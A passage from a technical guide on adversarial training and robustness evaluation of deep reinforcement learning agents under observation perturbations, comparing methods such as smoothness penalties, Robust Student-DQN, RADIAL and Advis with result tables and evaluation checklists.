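p = 0.4 · (1 − e) · max(0, 2u − 1)

The attack starts when the agent is halfway to its target return. In Pong, where returns run from −21 to 21, this is when the agent wins as many points as it loses. The factor 1 − e keeps the share of perturbed observations low while many of the agent's actions are random. The maximum share is 0.4, the highest perturbation probability from which DQNs recovered in the experiments above.

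The budget starts at 1/255. It rises by another 1/255 whenever the clean return is at least 18 and the return under constant attack is at least 15.

| Frames (millions) | e | Clean return | Return under attack | p | ε for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | −20 | Not tested | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.55 | −6 | Not tested | 0 | None |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | −15 | 0.08 | 1/255 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 15 | 2 | 0.26 | 1/255 |
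| 6 | 0.10 | 20 | 16 | 0.34 | 2/255 |
| 6.5 | 0.10 | 11 | −4 | 0.19 | 2/255 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 19 | 12 | 0.33 | 2/255 |

At 6 million frames, the agent passes both tests and the budget ε rises. Its clean return then drops to 11. This automatically lowers the share of perturbed steps, so the agent gets more clean experience to recover with. At 8 million frames, it plays well again on clean frames but doesn't yet withstand the new budget, so ε doesn't change.

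A temporary drop in clean return after each budget increase is normal, so the developer should wait until the buffer's contents have been fully replaced at least once before judging the new budget. With a buffer of a million transitions, this wait could take up much of the training run. Wu and Vorobeychik used a buffer of 50,000, partly to keep the perturbations stored in it up to date. It also makes sense to save the agent before each increase and go back to that copy if the clean return doesn't recover.

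Someone testing whether an outsider could corrupt training should keep p constant even when the return drops, since a real attacker wouldn't lower it. Runs at p = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would be especially useful because they would show where between 0.4 and 0.8 the agent stops recovering.

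## Training on perturbed observations without breaking the learner

After an agent acts on a perturbed observation, the training program has to record the step, using the perturbed observation or the true one. Suppose the catching agent sees x̃ in place of x, takes action a, gets reward r, and reaches a state with true observation x′ and perturbed observation x̃′. A DQN can learn from this step in three ways.

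| Method | What the buffer holds | What the value function learns |
|---|---|---|
| Act on x̃, store x | (x, a, r, x′) | The ordinary game, including the moves that the attack induced |
| Act on x̃, store x̃ | (x̃, a, r, x̃′) | What each action leads to when the screen looks like x̃ |
| Act on x, perturb only when computing the loss | (x, a, r, x′) | The ordinary game, plus a second lesson about observations near x |

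The choice changes the training target. Let x′ be the observation (0.5, 0.5) from the worked example, with r = 0 and γ = 0.9. The highest action value there is 0.65, for "right", so the target is 0.585. If the buffer holds the perturbed observation (0.6, 0.4) instead, the highest value is 0.68, for "left", and the target rises to 0.612 even though "left" is the worse move at the true observation.

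*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) avoids this with a different target. The agent acts on the perturbed observation, but the program updates Q at the true observation, and the target uses the true value of the action the attack will induce next. Here that action is "left", worth 0.60 at x′, so the target is 0.54. The value function then estimates how well an agent under attack would do in the real game.

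Storing the true observation is safe for Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen by any rule. But the network then never trains on the perturbed observation x̃, so it doesn't learn to respond to x̃ correctly. PPO can't just store the true observation, because its update compares the action's probability under the new and old policies, and both probabilities must be computed from the observation the agent acted on.

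If the program perturbs observations only in the loss, it computes each perturbation from the current network every time it samples x, so the perturbations stay up to date. But the agent then plays without attacks and may never reach the situations an attack would lead it into. Sun and Zheng object that such an agent chooses its actions from true observations during training and from perturbed ones afterwards.

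A developer testing whether an outsider could corrupt training has to store x̃, because the victim of a real attack doesn't have x.

### Why stored perturbations can upset training

Perturbed observations in the replay buffer bias the training targets because two different states can produce the same observation. The perturbations also go out of date as the network changes.

Even freshly computed perturbations can affect an agent inconsistently. Wang took 50,000 observations per game, attacked each from 50 random starting points, and compared the resulting action distributions. For ordinary PPO agents, the distributions often differed widely, even at the end of training. An agent's behaviour under attack can therefore change sharply from one step to the next while its weights stay the same. PPO relies on the policy changing gradually, and Wang suggests that these sharp changes are partly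 why agents trained under attack learn more slowly.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports that naive adversarial training, which attacks the agent while it learns, often fails outright. PPO agents attacked on half of their training steps barely learned to move. On the simulated walker, an agent trained this way scored −11 even without any attack, compared with 4,620 for an ordinary agent. PPO has no replay buffer, so the failure can't come from old perturbations stored there.

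The attack used in that training searched for the observation with the lowest estimated value. The same attack had almost no effect on a walker that had finished training. The damage during training probably came more from what the agent learned than from the moves the attack caused, although a partly trained walker may also fall more easily.

Wang's results are much better. Wang's PPO agents learned to play all three games even with seven-step PGD, on a budget of four grey levels, perturbing every frame from the start of training. The table compares them with two alternatives under Wang's attack on the whole action distribution.

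| Game | Ordinary PPO, clean | Ordinary PPO, attacked | Attacked from the start | Attacked after the first third | Played clean, record perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99 | −6 | 98 | 98 | 83 |
| Space Invaders | 2,836 | 63 | 2,558 | 1,975 | 2,000 |
| Carnival | 4,387 | 542 | 4,506 | 3,743 | 3,575 |

The last column mixes the storage options. The agent chose its actions from clean frames, and the program then perturbed a growing share of the recorded frames, up to one half. Each perturbed record therefore paired an action with a frame that the agent had not used to choose it.

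This is more direct evidence about timing than the backdoor experiments, and the early start did at least as well in every game. Wang's attack assumes a good policy, so the perturbations may have been fairly harmless at first. The comparison also favours the early start, because agents that were first attacked a third of the way through training had less time to adapt and made smaller updates as the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Each run lasted 100 million steps, so a developer who trains for fewer steps may not see the same recovery.

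### The training loop of Pattanaik and colleagues

Pattanaik and colleagues give this loop for a double DQN:

```
start from a trained network Q and its target network
repeat for each episode:
    x ← first observation
    until the episode ends:
        x̃ ← gradient search for a low-valued action at x
        a ← the action with the highest Q(x̃, a)
        x, r ← result of taking a in the true state
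        update Q by the usual double DQN rule
```

Starting from a pre-trained agent matters because the search uses the agent's own value estimates to find a bad action. The last line of the pseudocode is ambiguous about whether the update uses x or x̃, so two correct implementations could produce quite different agents.

Pattanaik and colleagues wanted agents that could cope with changes in the physics. They trained each agent with the default settings, then tested it while varying quantities such as the mass of the cart, the length of the pole and the power of the car. The hardened agents earned more reward than ordinary ones over a wide range of settings. On the car task, the gain was largest when the engine was only just strong enough to climb the hill, because no policy could succeed with a weaker engine and the ordinary agent already succeeded with a stronger one.

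None of these tests perturbed the hardened agents' observations. Zhang and colleagues later tested this on agents with continuous actions that had trained under this kind of attack on half of their steps. The lowest reward under attack fell from 606 to 41 for a simulated hopper and from 142 to 31 for a four-legged robot. It improved slightly on two of the five tasks. The loop may still help against changed physics, but it isn't a reliable defence against the attack it trains on.

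### Giving the values and the policy separate networks

Fischer and colleagues split the agent in two so that adversarial training can't spoil the value estimates. In their Robust Student-DQN, a Q-network learns the values and a second network, the student, plays the game. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The student chooses an action, with some exploration, and the program stores the transition.
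2. The Q-network learns from a batch of stored transitions in the usual way.
3. For each sampled observation x, the program looks up the Q-network's greedy action, a_Q.
4. A PGD attack perturbs x to push the student away from its own greedy action, giving x̃.
5. The student learns to choose a_Q at x̃, by minimising −log S(a_Q | x̃).

S(a | x̃) is the student's softmax probability for action a. Step 5 treats x̃ as a constant, so no gradient flows back through the attack. The method needs one more network and a second update per round.

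Fischer and colleagues argue that the Q-network should approach the correct values whatever the student learns, if the student explores enough. Because the student always lags behind its teacher, they quadrupled the noise that drives its exploration.

#### What happens to a wrong label

The split doesn't improve the label a_Q, which is still the greedy action of a network in training. If that action is optimal on 40% of screens, a student that matches it perfectly is also right on 40% of screens, with or without an attack.

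A wrong label does limited harm because the student usually takes the labelled action and so tests it, whereas an agent attacked during play rarely gets to test its greedy action. If the label is "right" and moving right loses the ball, the transition goes into the buffer, the Q-network lowers the value of that action, and the next label changes. This corrects mistakes much as an ordinary DQN would, except that the student has to learn the new label each time.

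A smaller version of the problem remains in step 4. Suppose the Q-network's best action has changed to "left" while the student still ranks "right" highest. The attack pushes the student away from "right", perhaps towards "left", which makes the training example easier when the attack was meant to make it harder. Using a_Q as the attack's label would avoid this.

#### Scores on five games

The table gives averages over 15 games. "Attacked" means tested under four-step PGD with ε = 0.004. The last two columns show results for students that were also trained against the sign-reversed attack.

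| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked | Student trained under attack, clean | Student trained under attack, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0 | 29.3 | 27.9 | 32.9 | 32.5 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 3 | 113 | 121 | 239 | 191 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 50.9 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 | 12,107 | 5,753 |

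The student kept most of its score under attack in every game. An attack with 50 steps did only slightly more damage than one with four. In Bank Heist and Road Runner, the standard deviations are often larger than the averages, so the differences between the student columns mean little.

It is less clear how well the split protects the Q-network from an outside attacker. The argument holds only if the transitions are clean, and Fischer and colleagues don't state whether the buffer held true or perturbed frames during the attacked runs. A developer hardening an agent can always store the true frames.

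A second version of the student is trained so that its robustness can be proved. The program computes bounds on the student's outputs that hold for every input within the budget, and trains the student to score the right action highest for all of those inputs. Fischer and colleagues phased this in from frame 500,000, raising the budget from 0 to one grey level by the end of training. On average, the finished students provably kept their action under changes of between 1.1 and 2.0 grey levels, depending on the game. Freeway and Boxing scores barely fell, but the Pong score dropped from 20.2 to 5.1.

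### Penalising change instead of choosing an action

Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty that can be computed without knowing the correct action. It penalizes the policy for responding differently to x̃ than to x. They measure the difference by the total variation distance D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

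Their justification is a bound on what the strongest attack can cost:

largest loss of value ≤ α · (largest D between any x and any permitted x̃)

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

R_max is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a mistake in the constant α and corrected it to 2R_max/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this changes α from 19,802 to 20,000 times R_max. They also proved the bound using the average D over the observations the agent encounters, which is closer to what the code minimises.

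The size of α matters more than the correction. With rewards between −R_max and R_max, no attack can reduce the return by more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), which is 200 R_max at γ = 0.99. The corrected bound is therefore tighter than this limit only if the average D is below 1 − γ, here 0.01. The bound is a reason to make D small, but it provides no useful guarantee for most agents.

#### The penalty for a DQN

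For a greedy agent, D is 1 if the perturbation changes the action and 0 otherwise, which gives no useful gradient. The DQN version therefore works on the values:

penalty = max { max over x̃ and a ≠ a* of [Q(x̃, a) − Q(x̃, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the greedy action at x, and c is a small positive constant. In the worked example with ε = 0.1, the worst permitted observation is (0.6, 0.4), where "left" leads "right" by 0.08, so the penalty is 0.08. Training lowers the penalty until "right" leads by at least c at every observation within the budget. The program adds the penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary loss on clean transitions.

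The formula uses a* as its reference point whether a* is good or bad. If "right" is a mistake, the ordinary loss will eventually lower its value and the penalty will switch to protecting "left". Until then, the two losses work against each other. A large penalty weight early in training could make a bad choice harder to unlearn, which is a reason to increase the weight gradually.

#### The penalty for PPO

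For a policy that adds normally distributed noise to its actions, Zhang and colleagues replace D with the KL divergence, which bounds it from above. The penalty becomes

½ · Σ over x of max over x̃ of Σᵢ [πᵢ(x) − πᵢ(x̃)]² / σᵢ²

The inner part is what the MAD attack maximises, so the agent in effect trains against MAD, without acting on the perturbed observations.

The program can search for the worst x̃ by taking gradient steps with added noise, or it can use convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on the penalty over the whole budget. Lowering this bound also limits the true penalty, and the same calculation can certify that no perturbation within the budget will change an action.

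#### Results against naive adversarial training

On Atari, the naive agents trained with half of their frames under attack. For all scores under attack, the attack is ten-step PGD with a budget of one grey level.

| Game | Naive, clean | Naive, attacked | Penalty by PGD, clean | Penalty by PGD, attacked | Penalty by relaxation, clean | Penalty by relaxation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
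| Pong | 10.1 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 25.4 | 0 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,126 | 9 | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| Road Runner | 22,944 | 14 | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

With relaxation, the program could certify every action in Pong and Freeway and 98% in Bank Heist, but only 48% in Road Runner.

Zhang and colleagues also compare these scores with those of the Robust Student-DQN, which are lower in most games. The comparison is uneven because their ordinary DQN scored 1,308 in Bank Heist while that of Fischer and colleagues scored 222, so much of the gap existed before either group added a defence.

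The PPO results show the same pattern. The attacked columns give the lowest average reward over five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Naive, clean | Naive, attacked | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 733 | 174 | 42 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

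The humanoid agent trained with the penalty did better than the ordinary one even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents of each kind, and the advantage under attack held for most of them.

The protection doesn't extend far beyond the perturbation budget used in training. Sun and Zheng tested DQNs trained with this penalty against perturbations of 15 grey levels, and the agents' scores fell to about −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. At one grey level, the learned attack PA-AD still lowered the Freeway score to 20.

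### Later methods

Sun and Zheng's own agents withstood the larger budget of 15 grey levels. For Atari, they trained a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to turn a perturbed frame into several plausible clean ones. The agent then takes the action whose lowest value across those frames is highest. Under these attacks it scored at least 18 in Pong and 28 in Freeway, although it had trained with a budget of one grey level.

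Sun and Zheng's training program stores cleaned-up versions of the true frames, a fourth storage option. This narrows the gap between what the agent learns from and what it later sees. They also found it helpful to start from an agent trained without attacks. The diffusion model slows the agent down, but a faster version recovers much of the speed.

#### Taking the direction from what happened

RADIAL (2021) judges actions from the agent's experience by estimating each action's advantage, or how much better it turned out than expected. The loss uses the lowest probability that any permitted perturbation could give an action if its advantage is positive, and the highest if its advantage is negative. The estimates can be noisy, but a bad action doesn't count as good just because the agent prefers it.

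*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) extends this to whole sequences with a method called Advis. Suppose an agent takes three good actions, each with a probability of 0.5, and perturbations could lower each probability to 0.4. The sequence would be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 times as likely under attack, so its return gets a weight of 0.51. If the agent takes three bad actions whose probabilities could each rise from 0.2 to 0.3, the return gets a weight of 1.5³, or about 3.4. The weighted average of the returns estimates how the agent would do under attack, using games played without one.

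The weights are multiplied together, so over a long sequence their product can shrink toward zero or become extremely large. Advis uses short stretches of play and raises the budget gradually. With similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.7 hours to train, compared with 2.2 for the penalty of Zhang and colleagues and 4.6 for alternating training with PA-AD.

#### Combining penalties and tuning their weight

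Researchers had noticed that adding Zhang and colleagues' penalty to other methods made agents more robust. To explain this, Andam and colleagues derived similar bounds for RADIAL and for WocaR-RL, which learns a separate worst-case value function. Both bounds include the distance D, and each method alone reduces only part of its bound.

They also let the training program set the penalty's weight. The developer chooses the largest acceptable loss under attack, say 20% of the current return. The weight rises while the bound exceeds that limit and falls otherwise. α is so large at γ = 0.99 that the limit requires an average D of about 0.001 or less, so the weight will probably rise for much of training. A limit of 20% gave the most consistent results. At 10%, one method's score on HalfCheetah fell from 4,680 to 888.

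The two 2026 papers used the same three robots and 2,328 learned attackers per agent, so their results can be compared in one table. Each figure is the lowest average return across three families of attack.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of Zhang and colleagues | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
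| ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 |
| Alternating training with PA-AD | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |
| RADIAL with the penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL with the penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| Penalty, self-tuned weight | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| RADIAL with the penalty, self-tuned weight | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |

Advis was the strongest method that used a single idea, but combinations beat it on two of the three robots. No method was best everywhere, and the most robust hoppers lost about a quarter of their clean reward. The alternating methods were at a disadvantage because every agent trained for 2 million steps, less than half of ATLA's original training, and without the additions that had made ATLA strongest.

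*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* trains against an adversary without the extra environment steps that alternating training requires. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) takes bounds based on the same distance D and applies them to policies with some of their weights removed.

#### Reducing the largest error

Robustness and ordinary performance may not conflict. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one under a consistency assumption, roughly that small perturbations don't change which action is truly best. The three-state game with no best policy breaks this assumption because its adversary could show the agent any state.

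If the assumption holds, an agent is vulnerable because its values are wrong at some observations, and an attacker finds those observations. Ordinary training reduces the average squared error, which can stay small while a few observations have large errors. The paper's method, CAR-DQN, instead minimizes an approximation of the largest error. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) develops the theory further and argues that the assumption is only a minor limitation in complex environments. This approach suits an agent in training because it aims to correct the values, including near observations where the current greedy action is a mistake, rather than defend that action.

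#### A fault in shared code

Anyone building on published code for these methods should check how it searches for the worst observation. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam and colleagues report that the code for Zhang and colleagues' penalty implements the noisy gradient search incorrectly, and that later projects copied the error. They also found that some components described in papers, such as the weights that WocaR-RL gives to critical states, were missing from the code. Their library, advrl, reimplements each method in a separate file.

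## Checking whether the attack and the training worked

A coding error like that one is easy to miss, because a faulty attack leaves the agent's return high, just as a robust agent would. Six checks help to tell the two apart. A developer should run them in this order, on a frozen copy of the agent:

1. Measure how often the attack changes the greedy action, counting only steps on which the agent isn't exploring. A rate near zero in an ordinary agent usually points to a fault, such as a zero gradient, a perturbation lost to rounding, or an outdated copy of the network.
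2. Find out whether the new action was worse, by playing out both actions from the same saved simulator state.
3. Measure the clean return. For a hardened agent, this shows what the robustness cost. In a test of whether an outsider could corrupt training, it shows whether the damage outlasts the attack.
4. Measure the return under the attack used in training. A high return shows only that the agent copes with that attack.
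5. Measure the return under stronger attacks, including PGD from several random starts and an adversary trained against this particular agent. The lowest result is the best estimate of the agent's robustness.
6. Measure the return under random noise of the same budget. If noise does as much damage as the attack, the gradient is contributing nothing. The fairest noise changes every component by exactly +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. Noise drawn evenly between those limits changes each component by only half as much on average.

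### Playing out both actions

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, judges a perturbation by its effect on the return, because a changed action isn't necessarily a worse one. A perturbation counts as harmful if it cuts the return sharply while a random perturbation of the same length barely affects it.

That test covers whole episodes. To test single decisions, a developer can do the following:

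1. Pick a random sample of the steps on which the attack changed the greedy action. At each one, save the simulator's state, the frame stack and any memory the agent has.
2. Take the clean greedy action, then play to the end of the episode without attacks and record the return.
3. Restore the saved state, take the action that the attack induced, and play on in the same way.
4. Repeat both with several random seeds, using the same seeds for each action, and subtract the second average return from the first.

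A positive difference means the attack did harm, and a negative one means it helped. This is the direct test for the sub-optimal policy problem because it doesn't use the agent's own estimate of how good either action is.

The difference in return depends on which policy finishes the episode. Suppose the ball is two steps from the bottom and will land two columns to the right of the paddle, so the agent can still catch it if it moves right but not if it moves left. If an untrained agent that always moves left finishes the episode, it misses either way and the difference is 0. If a good policy from an earlier run finishes it, the return is 0.9 after moving right and −0.9 after moving left, a difference of 1.8. Using the agent's own policy therefore measures how much return this agent currently loses from the changed action, while using a good policy shows whether the action was a mistake.

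A drop in training return doesn't show that the attack worked, because the return can fall even if the induced actions are harmless. For example, the attack on value estimates barely affected a robot already trained to walk, but another robot trained under it was unable to walk. The return can also stay level under a harmful attack if exploration hides the damage, or if the attack helps on some screens and hurts on others. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds that agents can sometimes switch to other actions and get about as much reward in the long run.

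An attack can raise the return. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested a PPO agent that had learned a lunar-landing game poorly. Averaged over budgets up to 0.05, its return was 28% higher under FGSM than without an attack, and 43% higher under PGD. They don't regard this as robustness, because the perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise on a weak policy.

The saved-state comparison examines one decision at a time, so it can miss an attack whose harm comes later. As with the delivery robot, the most harmful attack may allow a good move on the way to a trap. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) build such an attack. They first train a policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturb the victim's observations so that it imitates that policy. Playing whole episodes from the saved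 states, with the attack on and then off, would reveal this kind of harm.

### Reading a table of results

The figures below are invented and describe three agents in the catching game, with FGSM as the training attack. The percentages from the third row down are shares of balls caught.

| Check | Ordinary agent, early | Ordinary agent, trained | Hardened agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy action changed by FGSM | 91% | 88% | 12% |
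| Return lost per changed action | −0.04 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| No attack | 36% | 97% | 93% |
| FGSM | 39% | 8% | 90% |
| PGD, five random starts | 40% | 3% | 84% |
| Learned adversary | 30% | 1% | 47% |
| Learned adversary, range over five training runs | 28–33% | 0–2% | 21–66% |
| Random noise | 36% | 95% | 92% |

The top row shows that FGSM works on both ordinary agents, in the sense that it changes most of their actions. It rarely changes the hardened agent's actions.

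In the second row, the changed actions do not hurt the early agent and may help it slightly. Its greedy actions were no better than their replacements, so the attack needs another source for its labels. The changed actions are clearly worse for both the trained and the hardened agent, so the hardened agent is protected because its action changes less often, not because the replacements are harmless.

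Without an attack, the hardened agent catches 93% of balls and the trained agent catches 97%, so hardening reduced the catch rate by four percentage points. The hardened agent catches 90% under FGSM, 84% under PGD, and 47% under the learned adversary. It is much more robust than an ordinary agent, but a developer who tested it only with FGSM would call the training a success and greatly overestimate its robustness.

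Results also varied widely between training runs. One of the five hardened agents caught only 21% under the learned adversary, so a developer who trained a single agent could have reported anything from 21% to 66%. Random noise barely affects any of the agents, which confirms that FGSM beats the trained agent through the direction of its perturbations.

### When a weak attack looks like a robust agent

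Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on robots hardened with the smoothness penalty. The critic attack in the table is by Pattanaik and colleagues.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,710 | 3,789 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 4,867 | 4,875 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,805 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
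| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,589 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

All four robots look almost perfectly robust when tested with the critic attack alone. On the hopper, however, random noise did much more damage than the critic attack, a sign that the attack was failing. The learned adversary reduced the hopper's reward by 71%.

Even a learned adversary can be too weak if its settings don't suit the agent. Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produce the strongest adversary against one agent are often ineffective against another, so reusing the best settings from an earlier paper can make a new defence look better than it is. They therefore trained 2,328 adversaries per agent, whereas earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. Most developers can't train that many, but they can at least search for settings separately for each agent, using the same number of attempts each time.

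A weak attack may also be the result of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful although the network is still vulnerable. A DQN with widely spaced Q-values can cause this by accident. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that a defence may come to rely on masking despite its designers' best efforts. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists results that a sound evaluation should produce:

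- Iterated attacks do better than one-step attacks.
- White-box attacks do better than black-box attacks.
- Attacks that use gradients do better than attacks that don't.
- An attack with no limit on its budget always succeeds.

The list was written for classifiers. For an agent, it is safest to apply it to the share of actions the attack changes, since an attack can change more actions and still reduce return less. In the lunar-landing game, FGSM reduced a DQN's average return to 79% of its clean level, while ten-step PGD reduced it only to 85%. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step was enough to cross a decision boundary, but this doesn't explain why ten steps reduced return less. They don't report how many actions each attack changed, which would show whether PGD changed fewer actions or changed them to less harmful ones.

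The same benchmark includes a PPO driving agent that scored exactly 100% of its clean return under all three attacks and with every defence, even defences that ruined another driving agent's performance. Most likely, the agent takes the same action whatever it observes. Such an agent passes every robustness test, and only comparing it with a better driver would reveal the problem.

### The path-finding study of May 2026

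*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* trained four agents to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window around itself, encoded as ones and zeros that show obstacles, other agents and a hint towards its goal. All four use the same PPO network. If a perturbation makes one agent step into another's path, the whole group can get stuck.

The first defence, Adv-PPO, perturbs 30% of each training batch with a budget of 0.15 and adds two smoothness penalties. It attacks a frozen network because attacking the network being trained soon made the policy almost deterministic. The second defence fine-tunes the resulting network with MACER, a method that rewards the network for choosing the same action when random noise is added.

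The evaluation covers 21 settings from five families: FGSM and PGD at five budgets each, Gaussian noise at four levels, random black and white pixels at four rates, and the loss of whole input channels at three rates. Each setting runs for 30 episodes, and the success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals within 64 steps.

| Training | No attack | Average over 21 settings | Worst setting | PGD, five starts, ε = 0.20 | PGD, five starts, ε = 0.30 |
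|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 75.8% |

Both defences kept clean success within one percentage point of the ordinary agent's, and they rank in the same order in every column of attacked results. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The study reports that FGSM at ε = 0.20 cut the ordinary PPO agent's success to 2.5%, yet PGD with five random starts and the same budget left it at 72.5%. The better defence's gain over ordinary PPO is therefore 75 points when measured by the worst setting, but 10 points when measured by PGD at ε = 0.20.

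The study doesn't explain this gap. The PGD search may be faulty, or PGD may change as many actions as FGSM but cause fewer jams. FGSM computes the same perturbation whenever an agent sees the same window, so a stuck agent may repeat its mistake forever, whereas PGD's random start might let it escape. Counting the actions changed under each attack would help decide between these explanations.

A good average is also easier to get than it sounds, because 11 of the 21 settings are sensor faults that don't use the network's gradients. None of the 21 uses a learned adversary.

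#### Which version, and how many runs

The study saved the version of the agent that did best under FGSM and PGD in separate validation episodes. Choosing by success on clean observations usually picked an earlier, more fragile version. Choosing by performance under attack is a sensible way to pick an agent to deploy, but the final test then included the same kinds of attack used to pick it.

Reporting only the best version can also hide a collapse like the one under Wu and Vorobeychik's simple rising schedule. A developer should report both versions and plot the clean and attacked returns throughout training.

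The MACER result comes from three runs, which scored 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% in their worst settings. All three started from the same Adv-PPO agent, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the full training were repeated. The study also gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 4.9 points for MACER's average gain, but this comes from resampling the 21 attack settings and doesn't measure variation between training runs. The three seeds in *RoAd-RL* vary only the test episodes.

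Two other agents in the study, trained with the MACER objective to imitate an already trained agent, show that a stable agent can still perform poorly. One had the largest average radius within which its noise-averaged policy provably kept its action, 0.207 compared with 0.088 for ordinary PPO, but its success rate without an attack was only 57.5%. It had trained on situations its teacher reached and did badly in the ones it reached itself.

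### What adversarial training does to a policy

On clean observations, the path-finding agents lost almost nothing, but robots trained against the strongest adversary can lose most of their reward. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compares these robots with ordinary agents. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of episodes that would have to be under the worst attack for the robust agent to earn more on average than the ordinary one.

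| Robot | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Ordinary, worst attack | Robust, worst attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 44% |

A developer who fears a single catastrophic failure may still prefer the robust agent, but its average reward is higher only if attacks are very common. The robust hopper received a reward of 3,156 under a critic attack, 50% more than with no attack, which suggests that its policy was far from the best available.

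The paper accepts the argument behind CAR-DQN that robustness and ordinary performance need not conflict, and attributes the difficulty of achieving both to optimization. Training against the strongest adversary creates many robust but mediocre policies where gradient-based learning gets stuck. The paper's solution, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training. It achieved higher returns, both with and without attacks, than training against the strongest adversary throughout.

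Hardening can also make an agent vulnerable to different changes. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, computed the smallest perturbations that changed the actions of Atari agents. For hardened agents, these perturbations were broader and smoother across the screen, with less fine detail. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested everyday changes to the image. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 grey levels made a hardened agent's performance collapse but hardly affected an ordinary agent.

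Those shifts are larger than the one grey level the agent was hardened against, so the results don't contradict its training, but they do show that it became worse at something the ordinary agent could handle. Other results in the 2023 paper are mixed. Blurring the screen in BankHeist lowered the ordinary agent's score by 98% and the score of an agent hardened with the smoothness penalty by less than 1%, although Korkmaz had chosen the amount of blur to hurt the ordinary agent. A developer should add brightness, contrast, blur and small shifts to the tests, at several strengths.

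Korkmaz's 2021 paper also reports changing hardened agents' actions within the budget for which their defence was certified. A correct certificate rules this out for any observation it covers. In Road Runner, the original work had certified 48% of actions, so the attacks could have succeeded on the rest. In Freeway it had certified all of them, so either the two papers tested different agents or one of the calculations is wrong.

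### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*RoAd-RL* combines six agents, three attacks and a no-attack baseline with a range of defences that filter observations before the agent sees them. Several of these filters did more damage than the attacks. In the lunar-landing game, a detector meant to replace suspicious observations turned the DQN's return negative. Averaging the last three observations was the most reliable filter in that game. Each agent's score is divided by its own clean return, which is why the weak PPO agent looked so robust.

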